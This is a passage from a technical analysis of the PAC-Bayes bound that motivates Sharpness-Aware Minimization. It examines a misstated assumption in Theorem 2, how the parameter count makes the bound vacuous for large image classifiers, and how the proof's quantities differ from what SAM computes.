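Theorem 2 misstates the assumption that its proof needs. It states the assumption for noise of standard deviation $\rho$ on each weight, but the proof uses standard deviation $\sigma\approx\rho/\sqrt k$. In the running example, $\rho$ is a thousand times larger than $\sigma$, and the printed version describes noise vectors of length about $1{,}000\rho$, far outside the ball. The printed assumption does not imply the one the proof needs. Suppose the population loss is slightly lower at distance $\rho$ from $w$ than at $w$ itself, and much higher at distance $1{,}000\rho$. Noise of standard deviation $\rho$ then raises the average loss, as the theorem assumes, but noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ lowers it, so the last step of the proof fails.

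The slip probably comes from the middle of the proof, where Foret and colleagues set the standard deviation of $Q$ to $\rho$ while bounding the divergence, then switch to $\sigma$. One can easily fix this without changing the constants by writing $\sigma$ throughout, replacing $\rho^2$ with $k\sigma^2$ in the threshold for the easy case, and stating the assumption for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Of the later papers, *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer* (2023) repeats the assumption with $\rho$ although its proof uses $\sigma$. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) states it with $\sigma$, and *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* uses one value of $\sigma$ throughout.

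*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* avoids the assumption by stopping the proof a step earlier and bounding the average population loss under noise. Its guarantee therefore applies to a network with random weights, not to the single network that SAM returns.

### From the complexity term to weight decay

The theorem suggests choosing the weights that minimise its right-hand side. SAM minimises a modified version, in which Foret and colleagues keep the maximum but replace the square root with the weight decay term $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. They do this because, they say, the exact form of $h$ depends heavily on the details of the proof.

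The proof doubles the complexity term only to make the bound neater. The version with $k/4$ and a separate $1/\sqrt n$ is as valid as Theorem 2, but minimising Theorem 2 instead would penalise large weights exactly twice as strongly, which would change the trained network.

The two penalties also grow at different rates. When $\|w\|_2$ is much larger than $\rho$, doubling every weight adds only about $\ln4\approx1.4$ to the logarithm in Theorem 2, but it quadruples the weight decay penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. As the weights grow, the gradient of the square-root term therefore shrinks, while the gradient of the weight decay penalty increases.

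The substitution still has some justification. At weights that minimise the right-hand side of the theorem, the gradients of the maximum and the complexity term cancel. The complexity term and SAM's penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ both depend on the weights only through $\|w\|_2^2$, so their gradients point in the same direction, and they are equal when $\lambda=h'(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)/\rho^2$, where $h'$ is the derivative of $h$. With that $\lambda$, the same weights are a stationary point of SAM's objective. However, computing this $\lambda$ would require knowing the final weights in advance, and its value would inherit every loose constant in the proof.

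Foret and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ in their experiments instead of deriving it from the theorem. For the CIFAR networks, they searched jointly for the best learning rate and weight decay before applying SAM, and tuned $\rho$ separately. For the WideResNet-28-10 trained for 200 epochs, they used a weight decay of 0.0005 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the chosen $\rho$ was twice as large on CIFAR-100. In Theorem 2, the weights enter the penalty only through $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$, so changing $\rho$ would also change the penalty.

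## Where the number of parameters enters the bound

The number of parameters $k$ appears in several places in Theorem 2, but for a large network only the factor in front of the logarithm matters. The term from the union bound over priors also depends on $k$, but it is negligible in the running example. The factor $k$ comes from the length of Gaussian noise in $k$ dimensions.

### Fitting the noise into a ball

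The SAM proof relies on the fact that noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $k$ weights has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt k$. With $\sigma=0.01$, that length is 0.1 in a model with 100 weights and 10 in a model with a million.

SAM's radius does not grow in this way. Foret and colleagues tried the same six values of $\rho$, from 0.01 to 0.5, on all their CIFAR networks, and recommend 0.05 as a default. To keep the noise inside a ball of fixed radius, $\sigma$ must shrink roughly as $\rho/\sqrt k$, and the divergence for the best prior becomes

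$$\frac k2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right)\approx\frac k2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

Each parameter adds $\frac12\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$ nats to the divergence. The last column of the table shows how many weights a network can have before the divergence reaches 100,000 nats, the point at which the bound becomes vacuous for 50,000 examples.

| $\|w\|_2/\rho$ | Nats per weight | Largest useful $k$ |
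|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 289,000 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 43,300 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 21,700 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 14,500 |

Once the weight vector is ten times longer than $\rho$, the bound is vacuous for any network with as many weights as training examples. Shrinking the weights or enlarging the radius reduces the divergence only slowly, because a tenfold change in $\|w\|_2/\rho$ changes it by at most 2.3 nats per weight. A tenfold increase in $k$ multiplies the whole divergence by ten.

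The amount each weight adds to the bound's complexity term does not fall as the network grows, because the noise and the weights shrink at the same rate. In a network with $k$ parameters, a typical weight has size $\|w\|_2/\sqrt k$ and its noise has size $\rho/\sqrt k$. The ratio of noise to weight is $\rho/\|w\|_2$ for any $k$, so describing each weight to the precision of the noise takes the same number of digits in a small network as in a large one.

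One can also read the divergence as a comparison of volumes. Draws from the best prior have length about $\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+\rho^2}$, and the volume of a $k$-dimensional ball is proportional to the $k$-th power of its radius. The log of the volume ratio between a ball of that radius and SAM's ball, which has radius $\rho$, is exactly $\frac k2\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$. If both radii stay fixed, SAM's ball takes up a share of the larger ball that shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, however flat the loss is inside it.

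### Keeping the noise level fixed instead

The result is different if $\sigma$ stays the same as $k$ grows. Since $\ln(1+x)\le x$,

$$\frac k2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right)\le\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side has no explicit $k$ and equals the divergence when $P$ and $Q$ have equal width. The next table compares the two cases for a weight vector with $\|w\|_2^2=20{,}000\,\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is chosen so that they agree at $k=1{,}000$.

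| $k$ | Divergence, fixed $\rho$ (nats) | Divergence, fixed $\sigma$ (nats) | Noise length divided by $\|w\|_2$, fixed $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,522 | 1,522 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 15,223 | 5,493 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 152,226 | 9,116 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,522,261 | 9,901 | 7.1 |

With fixed $\sigma$, the divergence never exceeds 10,000 nats. At a million weights, however, the noise vector is seven times as long as the weight vector (last column), and a network perturbed that much would be very unlikely to still classify its training images correctly.

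Every bound that uses isotropic Gaussians and a prior centred at zero has this difficulty. The divergence stays below $2n$ only if $\|w\|_2^2$ is less than $e^{4n/k}-1$ times the squared length of the noise. In the running example, that factor is 0.22, so the noise must be more than twice as long as the weight vector. The bound can be informative only if the training loss stays low under noise of that size.

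### How dimension returns through the curvature

On average, the noise changes the training loss by the expected sharpness, which is about $\frac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The trace is a sum of $k$ eigenvalues, so it can grow with the network even though $\sigma$ stays fixed. The bound then depends on the dimension through the expected sharpness instead of the complexity term.

With SAM's noise level the opposite happens. Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference*, compare SAM with a Bayesian method that trains a whole distribution over weights. They set $\sigma^2=\rho^2/k$ and find an expected sharpness of about

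$$\frac{\rho^2}{2k}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

which is $\frac12\rho^2$ times the average eigenvalue. The division by $k$ removes the effect of adding up many directions, and $k$ appears in the divergence instead. Worst-case sharpness, by comparison, is $\frac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue.

Ujváry and colleagues point out that the proofs behind SAM and two of its variants give a stronger guarantee for the average loss under random noise than for the worst-case loss. If these proofs explained why SAM works, training with random noise should do at least as well.

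To test this, they replaced SAM's worst-case step with random noise of standard deviation $\rho/\sqrt k$. On CIFAR-10, all the methods performed too similarly for the comparison to show much. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for WideResNets of two widths.

| Network | SGD | Random noise | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-2 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 80.2% | 80.6% | 83.3% |

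Random noise achieved about three quarters of SAM's gain in the narrow network, but only about an eighth in the wide one. We would expect this if noise of length $\rho$ has less effect when spread over more weights. But two networks are little evidence, and Ujváry and colleagues warn that they lacked the computing power to tune the methods thoroughly.

### The best noise level

Since more noise lowers the divergence and raises the expected sharpness, some intermediate $\sigma$ gives the lowest bound. Foret and colleagues do not work it out, because they tie $\sigma$ to $\rho$, but their formulas are enough for the calculation. We give $P$ and $Q$ the same width, so that the divergence is $\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, drop the small term $\ln(n/\delta)$, and write $n$ for $n-1$. The amount that the bound adds to the training loss is then

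$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+\frac{\|w\|_2}{2\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

Assume that the trace is positive. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

$$\sigma^3=\frac{\|w\|_2}{2\sqrt n\,\mathrm{tr}(H)},$$

and at this noise level the sum equals

$$\frac32\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|w\|_2^2}{4n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

One third of it is expected sharpness, and two thirds are the complexity term.

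The best $\sigma$ depends on the trained weights, and the prior must have this width too, so the proof again needs a set of priors prepared in advance. A coarse set is enough here, because if neighbouring values of $\sigma$ differ by a factor of two, the best available one raises the sum by at most 12%, and twenty values add only $\ln20\approx3$ nats. The SAM proof needs a much finer grid because it fixes the posterior's width, whereas here the posterior takes the width of whichever prior we choose.

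The formula contains neither $k$ nor the largest eigenvalue. For a network with zero training loss, it is below 1 when $\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|w\|_2^2$ is less than about $1.2n$, or 59,000 for CIFAR-10. So flatness could be enough for an informative bound, but the curvature summed over all directions must be small, and so must the norm. Because of the cube root, lowering the bound from 1 to 0.1 would require a product a thousand times smaller, and halving it by collecting more data would take eight times as many examples.

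Suppose a network with a million weights and $\|w\|_2^2=100$ reaches zero training loss on 50,000 examples. Its curvature is 1 along each of 100 directions, equal to the largest eigenvalue Foret and colleagues measured after training with SAM. We vary the curvature along the remaining 999,900 directions.

| Curvature in the other directions | Trace | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 0.70 |
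| 0.001 | 1,100 | 1.23 |

Worst-case sharpness is the same in all three rows, at least to second order, but the bound becomes vacuous when enough directions have a curvature one thousandth of the maximum.

Even the first row is optimistic, because it relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss around $w$. The best noise level in that row is 0.061 per weight, so a typical noise vector has length 61, about six times the length of the weight vector, which is 10. The approximation describes the loss close to $w$, but it is not guaranteed to hold that far away.

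The approximation also requires a loss that is both bounded and smooth. The error rate is bounded, but it changes in jumps, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to estimate how noise affects the error rate. The Hessian of a smooth loss can have negative eigenvalues, so a small trace may result from large positive and negative curvatures that cancel. Ujváry and colleagues note that expected sharpness can be negative near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

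### Explicit and implicit dependence

A bound depends explicitly on $k$ if it changes with $k$ while we hold measured quantities such as the norm and the trace fixed. The bound in Theorem 2 depends on $k$ in this way. The cube-root formula can depend on $k$ only implicitly, through changes in the norm and the trace as a network grows.

A constructed example shows that the explicit $k$ can be unrelated to generalisation. Suppose we replace each weight in any trained network with the sum of $r$ new weights, each equal to the old one divided by $r$. The network still computes the same function, but it now has $rk$ parameters. Its squared norm falls by a factor of $r$. The loss has the same curvature along each new weight as along the old one, so the trace rises by a factor of $r$. The product $\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|w\|_2^2$ therefore stays the same, and so does the cube-root bound.

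The bound in Theorem 2, however, grows. In the new network, changes of length up to $\rho/\sqrt r$ produce exactly the same functions as changes of length up to $\rho$ in the old one, because $r$ small changes in the same direction add up. Using the radius $\rho/\sqrt r$ therefore leaves the maximum loss and the ratio $\|w\|_2/\rho$ unchanged. But the new network has $r$ times as many parameters, so the complexity term grows by a factor of about $\sqrt r$. Splitting every weight into four doubles this term, although the network makes the same predictions and is equally robust to perturbation.

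Removing $k$ from the formula doesn't guarantee a small bound for large networks, because the squared norm of the weights can still grow with width. Under common initialisation schemes, a layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs starts with $m^2$ random weights of variance about $1/m$, so its squared norm is about $m$. Making the layer ten times wider gives it a hundred times as many weights and ten times the squared norm. If the trace stayed the same and training did not change this scaling, the cube-root bound would rise by a factor of about 2.2.

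### Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue

*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* derives a bound that contains the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ instead of the trace. It assumes a loss between 0 and $B$ whose third partial derivatives are at most $C$ in size, and it shares the assumption that noise does not lower the population loss. With high probability,

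$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le L_S(w)+\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}+\frac{Ck^3\sigma^3}{6}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{k\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right)+2\ln\frac1\delta+4\ln(n+k)+O(1)}.$$

The proof follows the SAM proof up to the average training loss under noise, then expands that loss around $w$. The first-order term averages to zero. The second-order term averages to exactly $\frac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, but the proof applies $\nu^\top H\nu\le\lambda_{\max}\|\nu\|_2^2$ before averaging, which treats every direction as if it had the largest curvature and gives $\frac12k\sigma^2\lambda_{\max}$.

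How much the bound loosens when $k\lambda_{\max}$ replaces the trace depends on the spread of the eigenvalues. In the first row of the last table, the trace is 100 and $k\lambda_{\max}$ is a million. Using $k\lambda_{\max}$ in the cube-root formula raises the bound from 0.55 to 11.9.

The paper uses $\lambda_{\max}$ instead of the trace because the trace scales with the number of parameters, which makes models of different sizes hard to compare. But its theorem multiplies $\lambda_{\max}$ by $k$, and the product is at least as large as the trace. With $\sigma=\rho/\sqrt k$, the second-order term becomes $\frac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, the usual approximation to worst-case sharpness, and the square root again contains $k\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$.

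The cubic term is worse. At that noise level it equals $Ck^{3/2}\rho^3/6$, or about 21,000 times $C$ for a million weights and $\rho=0.05$. To keep it below 1 as $k$ grows, $\sigma$ would have to shrink in proportion to $1/k$, which is faster than SAM's ball requires. The penalty per parameter would then grow with $\ln k$ instead of staying constant.

The factor $k^3$ appears because the theorem bounds each of the $k^3$ third-order partial derivatives separately and allows all of them to reach the bound at once. If the theorem instead assumed that the third derivative along any unit direction is at most $M$, the cubic term would be about $M(\sigma\sqrt k)^3/6$. At SAM's noise level this equals $M\rho^3/6$, which has no explicit $k$.

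The paper concludes from its theorem that minimising the top eigenvalue is crucial for generalisation. An upper bound cannot establish this, especially since the same proof with the trace kept gives a tighter upper bound that does not contain $\lambda_{\max}$. The experiments are better evidence. The paper's method, Eigen-SAM, adds a component along the most curved direction to SAM's perturbation, and raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from 82.0% to 82.8%.

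### What later variants of SAM keep

Several later papers adapt the SAM bound to a modified method or a new setting. *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer* perturbs only the weights that a mask selects. Ujváry and colleagues propose Variational SAM, which learns a separate perturbation size for each weight. *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2024) combines gradients from training and validation batches. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) studies test data that come from a different source than the training data. All four bounds keep a term of order $k$ inside a square root.

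| Method | What changes in the bound | Term of order $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse SAM | The noise assumption concerns only the selected weights | $k\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$ |
| Variational SAM | An ellipsoid replaces the ball, and the left side keeps the noise | $O(k)$ |
| Agnostic-SAM | The bound uses validation examples | $k\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$ |
| SAM under distribution shift | Extra terms for sharpness and for the distances between the weights and between the data sources | $k\ln(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$ |

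(The table leaves out constants and the correction factor close to 1.)

For Sparse SAM, $k$ is still the total number of weights, not the number perturbed, because the proof needs noise on every weight. A weight without noise has a posterior of zero width, and its divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. The maximum in the theorem therefore still runs over changes to all $k$ weights, and the bound is the same whether the method perturbs half of them or 1%.

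In Variational SAM, $k$ also enters the bound through the number of priors. Foret and colleagues use priors that differ only in a single width shared by all weights, so the union bound adds little to the bound. Ujváry and colleagues instead cover a bounded region of weight space with priors centred at many different points, and also vary the width for each weight, so that some prior always lies near the posterior. The number of priors needed to cover a $k$-dimensional region grows exponentially with $k$, so its logarithm, which the union bound adds to the complexity term, is proportional to $k$.

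The theorem for Agnostic-SAM divides the order-$k$ term by the number of validation examples, which is usually smaller than the number of training examples. (The main text omits the term's square root, but the proof in the appendix includes it.) For a single network trained without the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound that doesn't depend on $k$. Nguyen and colleagues cannot use it directly, because they use the validation data to choose among the networks that minimise the training objective. In their practical algorithm, the training and validation batches come from the same data.

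Schapiro and Zhao also consider gradual adaptation, in which a network trains on a series of $T$ intermediate datasets that lead from the original data to the target data. They apply the SAM bound at every step, so the order-$k$ term enters the bound $T$ times, and one of their experiments has 50 steps. They summarise the result, up to logarithmic factors, as a rate of $T/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt{nT}$, where $n$ is the number of examples in each intermediate dataset. The rate omits $k$ because they treat the number of parameters as a constant, but the full theorem contains a term of order $T\sqrt{k/n}$.

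## How large the bound is for trained networks

Foret and colleagues did not report a value of their bound for any network, so we calculated the figures below from Theorem 2, with $\delta=0.01$. The main example is WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced this architecture and lists 36.5 million parameters for this version. The training set has 50,000 images, and Foret and colleagues chose $\rho=0.05$.

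The formula also needs the norm of the trained weights, which neither paper gives. The closest measurements are in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), where Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained several image classifiers with a penalty that pulls the norm towards a chosen target. They set each target slightly above the norm that the same network reached with ordinary weight decay, though the margin was sometimes larger: for a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, the target was 31.6 and the measured norm 24.5. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the WideResNet, the target was 50 on CIFAR-10 and 90 on CIFAR-100. A norm of a few dozen therefore seems likely for WideResNet-28-10, but the table covers a much wider range. The last column uses the smaller constant from inside the proof, $k/4$ instead of $k$, and includes the separate $1/\sqrt n$.

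| $\|w\|_2$ | Complexity term in Theorem 2 | With the tighter constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 100.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 105.3 | 52.7 |

For comparison, this network's test error after training with SAM was 2.7%. The exact norm hardly matters, because a hundredfold change in it changes the complexity term by a factor of only 1.6. We use a norm of 10 from here on, which is probably too small and would therefore make the computed bound too low.

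The other part of the bound, the highest training error within the ball, is much smaller. When Foret and colleagues searched for the worst point with five gradient steps, the training error on a CIFAR-10 batch rose by about 2.3, presumably in percentage points. A better search might find a worse point, but this term can never add more than 1 to a bound of 44 or 88.

The sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, which compares two Bernoulli distributions and never gives a value above 1, does not help either. The divergence between the posterior and the prior is about 193 million nats, or 3,868 per training image. Even if the noisy network made no training errors, the inequality would only guarantee an error rate below $1-e^{-3868}$, which differs from 1 only after about 1,680 decimal places.

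That number is easier to picture as a description length. Listing the correct labels of 50,000 images from ten classes takes $50{,}000\ln10$ nats, about 115,000. Describing the weights to the precision that SAM's ball allows takes 1,680 times as many. A description that long could contain all the labels many times over, so by this accounting, fitting the training labels is no evidence that the network has learned anything. Some PAC-Bayes bounds for CIFAR-10 are informative, such as 14.0% in *Bound to Disagree* (2026) and 0.495 in *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026), but they use priors learned from part of the training data.

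### What an informative value would require

The complexity term falls below 1 only if

$$k\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right)<4n,$$

up to small corrections. This is the condition from the start of the SAM proof, and we can solve it for the norm, the number of images or the number of weights.

With the other quantities fixed, the norm of the whole weight vector would have to be below 0.0037, or about 0.0000006 per weight across 36.5 million weights. Such a vector is much shorter than $\rho$, so the ball of radius $\rho$ around it contains the zero vector. A network with zero weights predicts the same class for every image, so it gets 90% of images wrong when there are ten equally common classes. The maximum in the theorem, and therefore the bound, is then at least 0.9.

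This argument applies to any radius, because the condition depends only on the ratio $\|w\|_2/\rho$. If a network has more than $4/\ln2\approx5.8$ weights per training example, the complexity term can be below 1 only if $\|w\|_2<\rho$, in which case the ball contains the zero network. On CIFAR-10 this threshold is about 289,000 weights. For any larger network, the SAM bound is at least 90%, the error rate of a constant guess, whatever the weights and radius.

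More training data could in principle make the bound non-vacuous. At norm 10, the complexity term with the tighter constant falls to 1 at about 97 million training images, nearly 2,000 times the size of CIFAR-10. With the constant in Theorem 2, this takes 387 million. The term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so even with the tighter constant, reducing it to 0.1 takes 9.7 billion images, and reducing it to the measured test error of 0.027 takes about 130 billion.

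A smaller network would also work, but with 50,000 images and a norm of 10, it could have at most about 19,000 weights. The smallest network in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's width comparison has 600,000. The table lists the CIFAR-10 test errors of their 40-layer networks, trained with ordinary SGD, and the complexity term each network would have at norm 10.

| Width factor | Weights | Test error | Complexity term, tighter constant |
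|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 million | 6.85% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 million | 5.33% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 4.97% | 21.7 |
| 8 | 35.7 million | 4.66% | 43.5 |

As the four networks get wider, the test error falls by about a third, but the complexity term grows almost eightfold. The bound therefore ranks them in the wrong order, and dividing it by a constant would not correct this. We assumed equal norms, but a different assumption would not easily reverse the ranking. The widest network would need a norm of 0.022 instead of 10 to have the same complexity term as the narrowest.

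### How little flatness changes it

A flatter minimum helps in this theorem by allowing a larger $\rho$ at the same maximum loss. Raising $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the complexity term in Theorem 2 from 88 to 82. Across the radii that Foret and colleagues tried, the term falls from 100 at $\rho = 0.01$ to 66 at $\rho = 0.5$.

We estimate that even a large reduction in curvature from SAM improves the bound only modestly. On a related network, SAM lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ from about 24 to 1.0. Since the worst-case sharpness is about $\frac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, this allows a radius $\sqrt{24}\approx4.9$ times larger at the same sharpness. Increasing $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.245 reduces the complexity term from 88 to 74, but the bound remains vacuous.

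The bound is not a reliable guide for choosing $\rho$, because minimising it gives an infinite radius. If a network has norm 10 and classifies every training image correctly, a ball of radius 20 around it includes the network with the sign of every last-layer weight reversed. That network ranks first the class that the original ranked lowest, so it gets every training image wrong, and the maximum error in the ball is 1. At this radius the complexity term is still 6.4, even with the tighter constant. As the radius grows further, the maximum error stays at 1 and the complexity term keeps falling, so the bound decreases towards 1.03 and is vacuous at every radius.

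An unbounded loss would give a finite optimal radius. The theorem does not cover such a loss, but if we add the theorem's complexity term to the quadratic estimate $\frac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ anyway, the sum is smallest at $\rho\approx4.1$ for $\lambda_{\max}=1$ and at $\rho\approx0.7$ for $\lambda_{\max}=24$. Both values are above the largest radius on the grid, and the first is about 80 times the value Foret and colleagues used for this network.

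Radii of that size would probably ruin training. Foret and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, trained a ResNet-32 with a two-stage version of SAM and measured its error on correctly labelled validation images. The error was 15.0% without SAM, 4.6% at $\rho=0.1$, 5.3% at 0.2 and 17.6% at 0.5. (The caption calls these figures accuracies, but the same method's test accuracy of about 95% shows that they are error rates.) The useful range of $\rho$ ends before 0.5, but the complexity term keeps falling far beyond that.

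### Reading the radius as noise per weight

One way of plugging in the numbers seems to give an informative bound. A reader who takes the misprinted assumption of Theorem 2 at face value might put $\sigma=0.05$ into the intermediate bound for the noisy network. At norm 10 the complexity term is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac k4\ln\!\left(1+\frac{100}{k\cdot0.05^2}\right)+53}{n-1}}\approx0.45,$$

where 53 is the sum of the small terms. But the noise vector now has length $0.05\sqrt k\approx302$, thirty times the length of the weight vector. Almost nothing of the trained network would survive this, and its training error would be close to the 90% of random guessing. Adding 0.9 and 0.45 gives a bound of 1.35. If the norm is 50, the complexity term alone is 2.2.

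Changing the noise level does not avoid the problem. The complexity term drops below 1 only if the noise is at least 13.5 times as long as the weight vector, compared with about twice as long for the network with a million weights.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, computed ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, as part of a baseline for a different method. For each network, Vashishtha looked for the largest Gaussian noise per weight that lowered accuracy by at most 3%, then computed the bound using a prior with standard deviation 1.

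| Network | Weights | Noise per weight | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7,850 | 0.070 | 7.65% | 45.2% |
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 0.048 | 2.62% | 148.2% |
| Deep convolutional network | 4,203,522 | 0.048 | 0.82% | 946.8% |

The second and third networks tolerated the same noise per weight, so the larger bound is due almost entirely to the number of weights. A posterior of width 0.048 under a prior of width 1 adds about 2.5 nats per weight to the KL divergence, regardless of how many weights there are. Using a prior width close to the typical size of the weights, as in the SAM proof, would reduce this term, so these bounds are larger than the best that isotropic Gaussians could give. Still, as with the wide residual networks, the network with the lowest test error has the highest bound.

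### Larger data sets and smaller models

Using a larger dataset than CIFAR-10 does not by itself make the bound non-vacuous. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, and ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, according to *MixtureGrowth* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained networks. Foret and colleagues also used $\rho=0.05$ for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The next table compares this case with WideResNet-28-10, the linear classifier on MNIST and a hypothetical model of 1,000 weights trained on 60,000 examples. All four rows assume a norm of 10 and $\rho=0.05$. The middle column shows $k\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)/(4n)$, whose square root is roughly the complexity term with the tighter constant.

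| Model | Weights per example | Ratio to $4n$ | Complexity term in Theorem 2 | With the tighter constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 730 | 1,934 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 21 | 57 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Linear classifier, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Model with 1,000 weights | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

ResNet-50 was trained on 24 times as many images as the CIFAR-10 network and has fewer weights, but its complexity term is still at least 7.5. Its measured error with SAM was between 20.9% and 22.5%, depending on how long it was trained. About 68 million training images would bring the complexity term down to 1.

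For the linear classifier, Theorem 2 is vacuous, but its tighter version can be non-vacuous if the maximum training error in the ball is below 0.4. Both versions give a meaningful guarantee for the smallest model, if it can fit its data. When the norm of the weight vector is 200 times the radius, the logarithm is about 10.6, so the tighter version needs at least 2.6 examples per weight to be non-vacuous and Theorem 2 needs at least 10.6. Modern image classifiers usually have many weights per example.

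Without the logarithm, the bound would still be vacuous for the large networks. If the order-$k$ term in the Variational SAM bound of Ujváry and colleagues were exactly $k$, the complexity term for WideResNet-28-10 would be about $\sqrt{730}\approx27$.

### The training loss and the augmented images

All these values treat the loss as the error rate, but SAM trains on a different loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, since that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. Capping the cross-entropy at some value $B$ and rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 would make the theorem apply, but it multiplies the complexity term by $B$. With a cap at $\ln10\approx2.3$, the cross-entropy of a uniform guess among ten classes, the 88 becomes 203.

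A better option is to bound the error rate and bring in cross-entropy afterwards. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) notes that the proof never differentiates the loss, so the theorem holds for the error rate even though it changes in jumps. The maximum in the bound is then the highest training error in the ball. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that image is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69, and the highest average cross-entropy in the ball, divided by 0.69, can replace the maximum. Low cross-entropy throughout the ball thus implies low training error there, but the complexity term is still 88.

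Foret and colleagues used data augmentation, training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. Padding a 32-by-32 image by four pixels on each side allows 81 crops, and flipping doubles this to 162 versions. Counting every version would give 8.1 million training examples, but the theorem assumes independent draws from the data source, and versions of the same photograph are not independent. Even if they were all counted, the complexity term would still be 3.5 with the tighter constant.

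The theorem still applies to a network trained with augmentation, because it holds for all weight vectors at once. It only requires evaluating the maximum training error on the 50,000 original photographs. Alternatively, the loss on each photograph can be defined as the average error over its 162 versions. The left side of the bound then becomes the error on randomly flipped and shifted test images. In both cases $n$ stays at 50,000.

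## What the theorem covers and what SAM computes

Even a much smaller bound would not explain why SAM works, because the quantities in the proof differ in four ways from those SAM computes.

| | In the proof | In the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights | Gaussian noise in all directions | One direction that raises the loss |
| Data that determine the change | The full training set | A small batch |
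| Highest loss in the ball | The exact maximum | An estimate from one gradient step |
| Network | Random weights around $w$ | The trained weights $w$ |

In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argue that the usual explanations for why SAM works, the PAC-Bayes bound and convergence to flat minima, are incomplete. Their experiments test several of the differences between what the theorem covers and what SAM computes.

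### Random noise and the worst direction

Like Ujváry and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the SAM proof introduces the worst case only in its last step, and that this step loosens the bound.

One experiment compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100: without perturbing the weights, with random noise, with a SAM step based on the gradient of the whole training set, and with a SAM step based on batches of 128 images. All four used batches of 128 for the downhill step. Random noise and full-set SAM did little to improve test error, while SAM on batches of 128 clearly improved it.

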